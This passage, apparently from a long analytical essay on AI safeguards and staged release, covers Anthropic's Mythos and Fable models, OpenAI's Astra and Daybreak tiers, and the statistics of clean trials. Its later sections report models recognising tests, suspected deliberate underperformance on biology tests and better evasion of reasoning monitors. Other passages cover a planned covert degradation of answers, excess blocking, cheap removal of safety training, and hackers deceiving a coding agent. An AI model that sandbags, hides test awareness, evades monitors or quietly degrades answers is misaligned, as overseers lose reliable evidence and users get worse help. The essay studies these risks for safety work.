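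These figures measure changes in the number of blocks, not the share of remaining blocks that are wrong. TecAdmin describes the 55 per cent as a fall in blocks "on legitimate requests", but Help Net Security's account covers all blocks. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, as Anthropic says, and users were asking for similar things, then about 55 of every 100 blocks on Fable 5.1 were unnecessary.

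Some professionals still can't use the public version of a model for their work. In August, Fable 5 was still passing questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it was not usable for drug development. OpenAI says the safeguards on its GPT-6.2 models also restrict some legitimate security testing. Anthropic lets verified organisations apply for a version with fewer safeguards, which helps an established laboratory more than a student working alone.

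Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap. But a score with safeguards on combines the results of two models, and turning them off would mean measuring a model that the public can't use.

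Restrictions that users can't see are worse than visible ones. Users who are openly refused can rephrase the question, appeal or go elsewhere, but they may act on a deliberately poor answer. At launch, Anthropic planned to quietly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing competing language models. After researchers protested, it made the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

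### Services instead of one general agent

All these measures try to contain abilities that the system already has. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that people could instead get everything they want from advanced AI through a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. One might translate documents, another might design circuits and a third might check the designs. Some would help develop new services, so progress could speed up without any single system that improves itself or pursues long-term goals.

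Narrow services, such as translation, should be easier to control than general systems. Testers can come closer to a full list of what a translation service should do, and the service doesn't need money or extra copies of itself to translate. People can also compare the work of several services that different teams trained separately.

Buyers, however, want agents, as Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report. A tool that only advises has to wait for a person to act, while an agent can act at once and learn from the result. An agent can also choose what to try next, which may make it better at the task. OpenAI's dots suggest that Branwen was right about demand. Drexler can reply that many customers want a finished job and don't care whether an open-ended agent did it. An agent that books one flight and then stops is still fairly close to a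 service.

Companies have also moved away from narrow training and now mostly instruct one general model to act as a translator or a help desk. Such a product looks like one of Drexler's services, but its limits come from instructions and filters, and the underlying model keeps its general abilities.

Even truly narrow services could add up to a general system. A planner, a web browser, a code writer and a payment tool are each limited, but a short program that connects them can do most office work. Google already sells something similar with more general parts. According to TecAdmin, its Gemini 4 Neon can direct several copies of a smaller model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in parallel. Drexler accepts that people could build agents out of services, but argues that they don't need to. Limiting each part is therefore not enough. Someone also has to control the connections, for example by requiring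 a person to approve any payment the planner requests.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general AI system that is not an agent. The system, called Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to work out the probability that a statement is true.

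The system is meant to average over all plausible theories instead of trusting the best one. Suppose an agent wants to run a new chemical process. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.1 per cent. Another, with a probability of 10 per cent, puts it at 20 per cent. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2.1 per cent. With a safety limit of 1 per cent, a system that trusted only the likelier theory would allow the process, while the Scientist AI would block it.

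One use that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI is blocking dangerous actions by agents. This is their best answer to the objection about buyers, because customers could keep their agents and add the Scientist AI as a guardrail. But a guardrail is a filter, so the result of Ball and colleagues applies to it. If the agent can understand things that the guardrail can't, some dangerous plans may get through. The guardrail would probably have to be about as capable as the agent, which would make it expensive to run on every action.

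A few lines of code can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal and carrying out each answer. Restricting the system to answering questions could still prevent misaligned conduct, because the system would not be pursuing an aim of its own. The restriction would do much less to prevent misuse, so a public version would also need refusals, classifiers and identity checks.

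It is also uncertain whether anyone can build such a system. Listing every plausible theory of the world is impossible, so a real system would have to approximate, and it might leave out the theory that predicts the accident. In the example, leaving out the second theory lowers the estimate from 2.1 to 0.1 per cent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want something closer to a proof. Their programme has three parts:

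- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the refund agent, the world model would describe the shop's orders and payments, and the specification might be the cap of 50 euros per order. The verifier would then check that the cap holds for every possible customer message, including those no tester has thought of.

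But the agent could meet this specification and still lie about whether a parcel arrived, because the specification has no rule against lying. Adding a rule against false statements would require a mathematical definition of a false statement and a world model that includes where the parcel really is. Developers can close each gap they notice in this way, with extra work, but the proof doesn't reveal gaps that nobody has noticed.

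The world model can also be wrong. If the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most ε when the model is accurate, and the chance that the model is inaccurate is δ, then the total chance of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and the model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, this bound is about 1 per cent. Once ε is much smaller than δ, a better proof barely lowers the bound, so further effort should go into improving the model.

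Buyers may not want to wait for this, since writing a specification takes time and a general assistant would need one for nearly everything people do. The programme is more promising if a general system stays in the laboratory and designs narrower ones. The general system might design a controller for a power grid, along with a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within set limits. Only the controller would go into use. Engineers already have good models of power grids and clear limits for them, and they can check the proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

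## Release in stages

A developer that can't prove a system safe for everyone can give it to a few people first, watch what happens, and then decide whether to release it more widely. The developer chooses who gets it first, which interface they use, which safeguards to remove for them, how much the system may do on its own, and how much each customer may use it.

These choices can vary separately. Anthropic's security partners got Mythos 5 in June 2026 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned the reverse for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. An interface can also restrict some uses. Help Net Security reports that corporate customers outside Anthropic's vetting programme for security work can use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, inside a product called Claude Security. The product scans code for vulnerabilities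 and tracks whether anyone fixes them, which is a much narrower use than an open conversation with the same model.

A company may limit how much people use a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and to charge for use after that, because it was unsure it would have enough computing capacity. Such a limit also slows a model's spread, but it ends when the company has more capacity, whether or not the company has learned more about the risks.

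Developers have staged autonomy the least. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans while a person checks along the way, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is already close to the top of this scale. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in one engineer's experiment it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote and tested a prototype operating system around the clock for eight days.

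### From GPT-2 to structured access

The term "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake text, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months of 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each size as soon as it came out, so the stages limited how capable the available model was but didn't restrict who could use it, and OpenAI could not undo a release. In May it also published sample outputs from all four sizes, including the two it was still holding back, so that researchers could train programs to detect machine-written text.

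When OpenAI released the largest model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence that the stages worked, because GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study detection, but two researchers from Brown University trained their own model of the largest size and published it in August, before the delay was over.

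Later work paid more attention to how people access a model. Toh and Jain credit Toby Shevlane with the idea of structured access (2022), in which a developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Irene Solaiman (2023) placed the options on a gradient: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. Each step toward openness gives up some control. Structured access lets a developer reverse a step, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

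The industry adopted limited release before it had much evidence about the practice. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, advises developers to try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before they consider full deployment, but calls this "an emerging and less-explored guardrail".

### Claude Mythos Preview

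On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model could find unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the same skill could speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. It therefore gave the model to a small number of partners, for defensive security work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The same day, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

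Eleven large organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In it, Anthropic also promises up to $100 million in usage credits.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

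According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision not to release the model generally did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. The company could therefore have sold the model to everyone without breaking its policy, and another developer with a similar policy might do so.

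### One model with two levels of safeguards

In its announcement of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said that it had "yet to develop" them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had done so either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to everyone and described the safeguards as robust enough for general use.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but with Fable 5 it accepted less precision to keep them strong. The classifiers diverted requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, so most customers noticed little. To show that the safeguards were strong, Anthropic reported that paid outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

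Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, the same day. Business customers of either version had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. This helps against users who split a forbidden request into harmless parts, but it somewhat reduces everyone else's privacy.

Anthropic has since repeated the pattern. Axios reported that on 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. A third pair followed on 9 November. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, but security teams and life scientists can now apply for the restricted version through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

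A staged release no longer has to end with everyone getting full access. GPT-2's sizes came out one after another until all of them were public, whereas Fable and Mythos are on sale at the same time. Anthropic hopes to open Mythos more broadly, but the public version may never lose its safeguards. In that case, vetting would be a lasting condition of fuller access rather than a temporary step before general release.

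### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

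OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that they include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Everyone else got a version with more safeguards. On 3 September, that version went to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the wait frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

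OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as an attack, even when it is unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The difference makes sense because there may be nobody watching a task sent through the API.

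Daybreak itself has two tiers. Most approved defenders start in Daybreak Blue, which offers general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity and is for specialised work such as developing exploits. Members of both have to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and sign legal attestations. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives the results of an internal OpenAI test with advanced requests, such as getting round a login:

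| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

Daybreak Blue membership barely helps with requests of this kind. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Only Daybreak Red solves that problem for the hardest work.

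OpenAI also staggers access within Daybreak Red. On 5 November it gave a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected members and promised that the others would get it over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all members the same day.

### Learning from use

Users find faults and uses that testers didn't think of. OpenAI bases its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on this. Since 2023 it has argued that a developer learns to run powerful systems safely by running them in the real world, with quick feedback and frequent corrections. It also argues that a series of moderate steps gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to see what the technology does and adapt, whereas a sudden jump after years of private development would give them none. OpenAI planned to widen access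 to Astra's cyber abilities gradually too. Fortune reports that it would watch how the model performed among the first testers and admit more people through Daybreak Blue once it was confident of "the right calibration".

Staged release keeps each new model from most people for a time, even though iterative deployment is a reason to put it into use early. The two approaches are compatible only if the developer can learn something about the wider public from the small group that gets the model first.

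Glasswing's partners could do this only in part. Their work showed that checking, disclosing and repairing vulnerabilities now took longer than finding them, and Anthropic shifted its support accordingly. But a group chosen for its good intentions teaches a developer a lot about honest use and very little about misuse. A security engineer at Cisco, for example, has no reason to spend weeks trying to trick the model into helping with a robbery. Anthropic accepted this at the time, and based its bug bounty and its tracking of malicious users on generally available models "due to the unusual nature of the release".

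### A head start for defenders

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so it matters who finds them first. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Attackers who later get a comparable model won't be able to use the flaws that the partners have already repaired.

This argument depends on flaws being repaired faster than the ability to attack spreads. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it had admitted about 200. The partners maintain code that many others rely on, which makes this gap less serious. If the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, though customers who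 never install it remain vulnerable.

Months of early access evidently did not rid the web browser Firefox of serious faults that a stronger model could find. Its maker, Mozilla, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to harden it. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler faults, but that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the rate of discovery compared with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity.

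Defenders therefore need a new head start with every model, and they must use it to make repairs. Accounts of the latest repairs differ. CNA reported on 5 November that Mozilla had begun to release fixes, while The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, wrote in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) that all the reported vulnerabilities had already been patched.

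### Keeping mistakes small

A fault does less damage when fewer people are using the system. Suppose a serious fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. If 10,000 users each have ten sessions a week, the developer can expect one failure a week and has a 98 per cent chance of at least one within four weeks. If the system had gone straight to a billion users with one session each in the first week, the same fault would have caused about 10,000 failures that week.

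Small stages miss rarer faults, though. A fault that appears once in ten million sessions has only a 4 per cent chance of showing up in those four weeks. To catch it while keeping the harm tolerable, the developer needs several stages, each larger than the last. Most of the 2026 rollouts had few stages. Astra was due to go from a limited set of organisations to OpenAI's paying customers within days.

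The argument also assumes that damage grows with the number of users and that the developer can undo a stage of the release. Both assumptions hold for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but they fail for a system that can help someone build a weapon. If one user in a small first stage got help with a dangerous pathogen, that user could cause as much harm as one among a billion users. The developer could withdraw the user's access but couldn't take back what the user had learned.

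### When staging may add little

A sceptic can argue that staged release is unnecessary if a developer's tests find every dangerous ability, its safeguards resist attack with some margin to spare, and it monitors use for jailbreaks. A small first stage should then teach the developer nothing new. Most new models are also only slightly better than the last, so releasing one to everyone at once would cause little sudden change.

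The argument is sound, but its conditions were not met in 2026. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a larger jump than most earlier releases. It also acknowledged finding mistakes late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Newer Claude models more often treat a situation as a possible test, which makes the tests harder to rely on. As long as developers have such doubts, a limited release is a second check that takes little extra effort. It would be a poor substitute for testing, since early users can get hurt.

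### Leaks and misuse by those admitted

Each organisation that a developer admits adds another place where an account could be stolen or an employee could be dishonest. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of such a failure per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5 per cent with 50 partners, 18 per cent with 200 and 95 per cent with 3,000. The Vanguard USA reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

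Unauthorised users may already have accessed Mythos despite its restricted release. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* lists a news headline about such access, and TechYes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos* (2026) calls Glasswing "not entirely watertight". Neither is a first-hand account, so they are reason for suspicion rather than proof.

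Unauthorized access to a hosted model is much less serious than a leak of its weights, because the intruder has only an account, which the developer can monitor through logs and close. Vetting users also gives the developer more reliable information than the users' own claims. In August 2026, for example, hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and then used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat.

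### Who gets chosen

Glasswing's eleven launch partners are all based in the United States, and most are among the country's largest companies. A head start in security is also a commercial advantage, since a bank with access to Mythos can find and repair flaws in its systems while a smaller rival remains unaware of its own. The choice of who gets early access is harder to assess when it is secret, as with OpenAI's unnamed testers.

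Anthropic can reply that attackers would do the most damage through software that everyone uses, much of which large American companies make. That is a fair defence of the first few weeks, and the June expansion, lower prices and open application process have since widened the selection. But the defence gets weaker the longer a vetted tier lasts. The need to protect the most widely used code justifies admitting its maintainers first, but it doesn't justify keeping a hospital in Kenya waiting indefinitely.

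Publishing the weights would not automatically help the hospital either. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, observes that people may still be unable to use a freely licensed system if they lack the computers, data and expertise to run it. A hosted model that the hospital could afford might serve it better.

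### When someone publishes the weights

Once anyone can download a model, its developer has no release stages left to decide on, and removing the model's safeguards can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200. Toh and Jain infer that testing a published model provides little information about modified versions, which may lack the safeguards the original had when it passed.

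A competitor can also end a staged release. If one company openly publishes a model as capable as one that another company is still releasing in stages, attackers can use the open model, and the second company's limits then mainly restrict defenders. According to the Vanguard USA, some security researchers already make this complaint about Daybreak Blue, saying they face attackers who run open models with the guardrails removed.

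Staging still helps up to that point. A dangerous ability does less harm if defenders have had a year with it before it becomes public. A developer can also publish the weights of its weaker models and keep the strongest ones hosted. But the head start lasts only until the least cautious developer able to build a model with that ability publishes one, and no company can control that date alone.

### Tiers run by regulators

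So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whom to admit, though governments have some influence. Anthropic expands access to Mythos in consultation with the US government, and after the suspension in June it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the whole process. Their proposal has three tiers:

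- Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
- Tier 2, for research and development, contains substantially more capable models. Users register, and checks on identity and use get stricter as the models get more capable.
- Tier 3 contains systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes and with full records, and nobody may publish the weights.

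A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose an AI school tutor has moderate ability but can work for days with authority to act outside the classroom. Its purpose would put it in Tier 1 and its ability in Tier 2, but its autonomy would put it in Tier 3, and labeling it a tutor would not lower that tier.

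Toh and Jain also give a rule for how widely a system may spread. They write X for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously), and require

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit B must never rise as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and must never fall as demonstrated safety increases. It reaches zero at a maximum capability beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system. But these conditions specify no other values for B, so two regulators could follow them and still disagree about a particular model.

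Public bodies would have some advantages over companies. They have no product to sell, and they could publish their criteria and hear appeals from applicants that a developer had turned down, such as a small firm or a foreign hospital. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier systems concentrates power, that model weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They expect dangerous models to keep spreading under their tiers, but less often and at greater expense.

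The bigger difficulty is how much the public would lose. OpenAI's dots, which act without a prompt, and Fable 5.2, with its thousand subagents, are probably at level 3 for autonomy and therefore in or near Tier 3. Under the rule as written, a regulator would have to take both away from ordinary customers or move the boundaries to allow them. Regulators may also restrict access on grounds that have little to do with purpose or safety, as the US order of June 2026 did when it excluded users of Fable 5 by nationality.

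## Deciding when to widen a release

Suppose a developer gives a new system to a small group, and after 100,000 sessions nobody has reported a serious failure. Whether that justifies a wider release depends on how rare a failure the group could have noticed.

### What a clean trial proves

If the system fails with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run satisfies

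(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is nearly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 sessions without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. At a billion sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day.

The true failure rate may be below the limit, or even zero, but the developer can't tell zero from 2 in 100,000 with a clean trial of this size. To lower the limit to one failure a day at a billion sessions a day, the developer would need three billion clean sessions, as many as three days of full release would produce.

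The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(nd). Users soon notice when an agent deletes their files, but a customer whose agent gets a refund by lying to a shop about a parcel may never learn of the lie. If people notice one such lie in ten, 100,000 sessions with no observed failures are consistent with as many as 300,000 lies a day at full scale. Developers rarely know d, but they could estimate it by planting known failures in their logs and counting how many the reviewers find.

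Sessions may not be independent either. Suppose 1,000 people had 100 sessions each, and whether the system fails depends mostly on who is using it. The trial is then closer to 1,000 observations than to 100,000, and the limit is about 3 users in 1,000. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 3.6 million people.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to set the size of the next stage. Suppose the developer notices half of all failures and wants the limit to imply no more than 30 failures in the next stage. After n clean sessions, that stage can have 30 × 0.5 × n / 3 = 5n sessions. At five times the size each step, the release would grow from 100,000 sessions to a billion in six steps if every stage stayed clean. If the developer would accept only three failures, the next stage could be no larger than the last, even with perfect detection. So for the most serious harms, counting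 clean sessions never justifies a much wider release, and the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer can learn more from the same sample by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour in response. For a particular harmful text, researchers can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to produce the text. For broader behaviour, they can estimate it by sending the same query many times.

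Most queries have an elicitation probability near zero. The danger comes from the few worst ones, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in a small sample with extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries, their forecast has the form

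−log p(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b come from fitting the worst cases in the sample.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10⁹ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 at 10,000 queries, 2.7 at 100,000 and 1.8 at a million. The worst query in a million would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

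Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from small sets of queries and comparing them with what happened in much larger sets. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. The method could predict when bad behaviour would emerge across up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained.

That is a big improvement on counting failures, but a thousandfold extrapolation from 100,000 queries reaches only 100 million, a tenth of one day's queries in the example above. The forecast also covers only behaviour the testers thought to score, and it assumes later queries come from the same population as the sample.

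### Why a small group can mislead

A developer learns little about misuse from a vetted first group, however many clean sessions the group has. Suppose one session in 10,000 after general release is an attack, and one attack in 100 succeeds. At a billion sessions a day, that is 1,000 successful attacks a day. Attackers also search for the worst query and share it when they find it, so a forecast of misuse based on ordinary traffic will be too low.

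The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this suspicion in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the unrecognised tests provide evidence. With recognition at 41 per cent, 100,000 clean tests would count as about 59,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3 to about 5 in 100,000. That correction is small, but it assumes the model recognises tests at random. The model seems more likely to recognise the contrived scenarios that testers build to tempt it, so the tests of the worst conduct may be the least informative.

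A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also deliberately underperformed on biology tests. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio's results were mixed. Deliberate underperformance could explain the disagreement, but so could differences between the tests, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

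OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for that rate, according to The Indian Express. This is sensible, but a developer could meet such a threshold by training a model not to mention its suspicions. OpenAI's advice to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders should help, because training then can't directly reward a model for innocent-looking reasoning. Even so, thezvi writes that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of some tests without saying so.

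Tests can also look more like ordinary work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that before employees use a new model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI replays records of earlier work done with its coding tool, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on using such simulations to forecast misaligned behaviour. These simulations contain fewer signs that the model is being tested, but OpenAI's employees are again a small and unusual group of users.

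New tools and longer tasks can also make old evidence out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a case of this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Limited use inside the company of a model trained to work on long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The limited release revealed these failures only because employees gave the model the long tasks it was built for. A developer that tries out a chatbot with a small group and then adds a web browser and a payment tool should restart its count of clean sessions from zero.

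### Capability thresholds

A gate is the decision point between two stages of a release, together with the evidence needed to pass it. Companies mostly base their gates on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it. The stricter rule makes sense because a model that can break into well-protected systems may do so before it is released.

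OpenAI applies these thresholds to biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse. When it updated the framework in 2025, it left long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a category for further research because it did not think they met the criteria yet. The control failures that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026 were therefore in areas where it had set no threshold.

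According to OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

A threshold determines when safeguards are due, but not how good they must be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and people must judge what is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. A numerical standard could instead require, for example, 95 per cent confidence that attacks succeed in fewer than one in ten million sessions. The company would need at least 30 million sessions without a successful attack, or a good forecast of the attack rate, and outsiders could check whether it had met the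 standard.

Testers also need to find a model's full abilities, or they may wrongly place it below the threshold. Company policies commonly include a commitment to do this, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and many also commit the company to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are in place. A model that hides its abilities during a test undermines both commitments.

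### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To release the system, the developer has to make this argument, not just report that no test found a problem. OpenAI's Control Room now requires a safety case for agents in research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the arguments that developers typically use: the model can't do the dangerous thing, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try.

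OpenAI can't argue that GPT-6.2 Astra lacks dangerous cyber abilities, because it has itself rated them Critical. It can argue that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, but the evidence comes largely from tests that the model increasingly recognises. OpenAI therefore has to rely mainly on the argument from safeguards, and thezvi quotes the system card on two weaknesses in those. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted which requests they refuse, which by thezvi's account only partly solved the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning.

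In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover only this kind of training and, as The Indian Express notes, not internal or external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow releases but increase the company's confidence in them.

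### OpenAI's three stages

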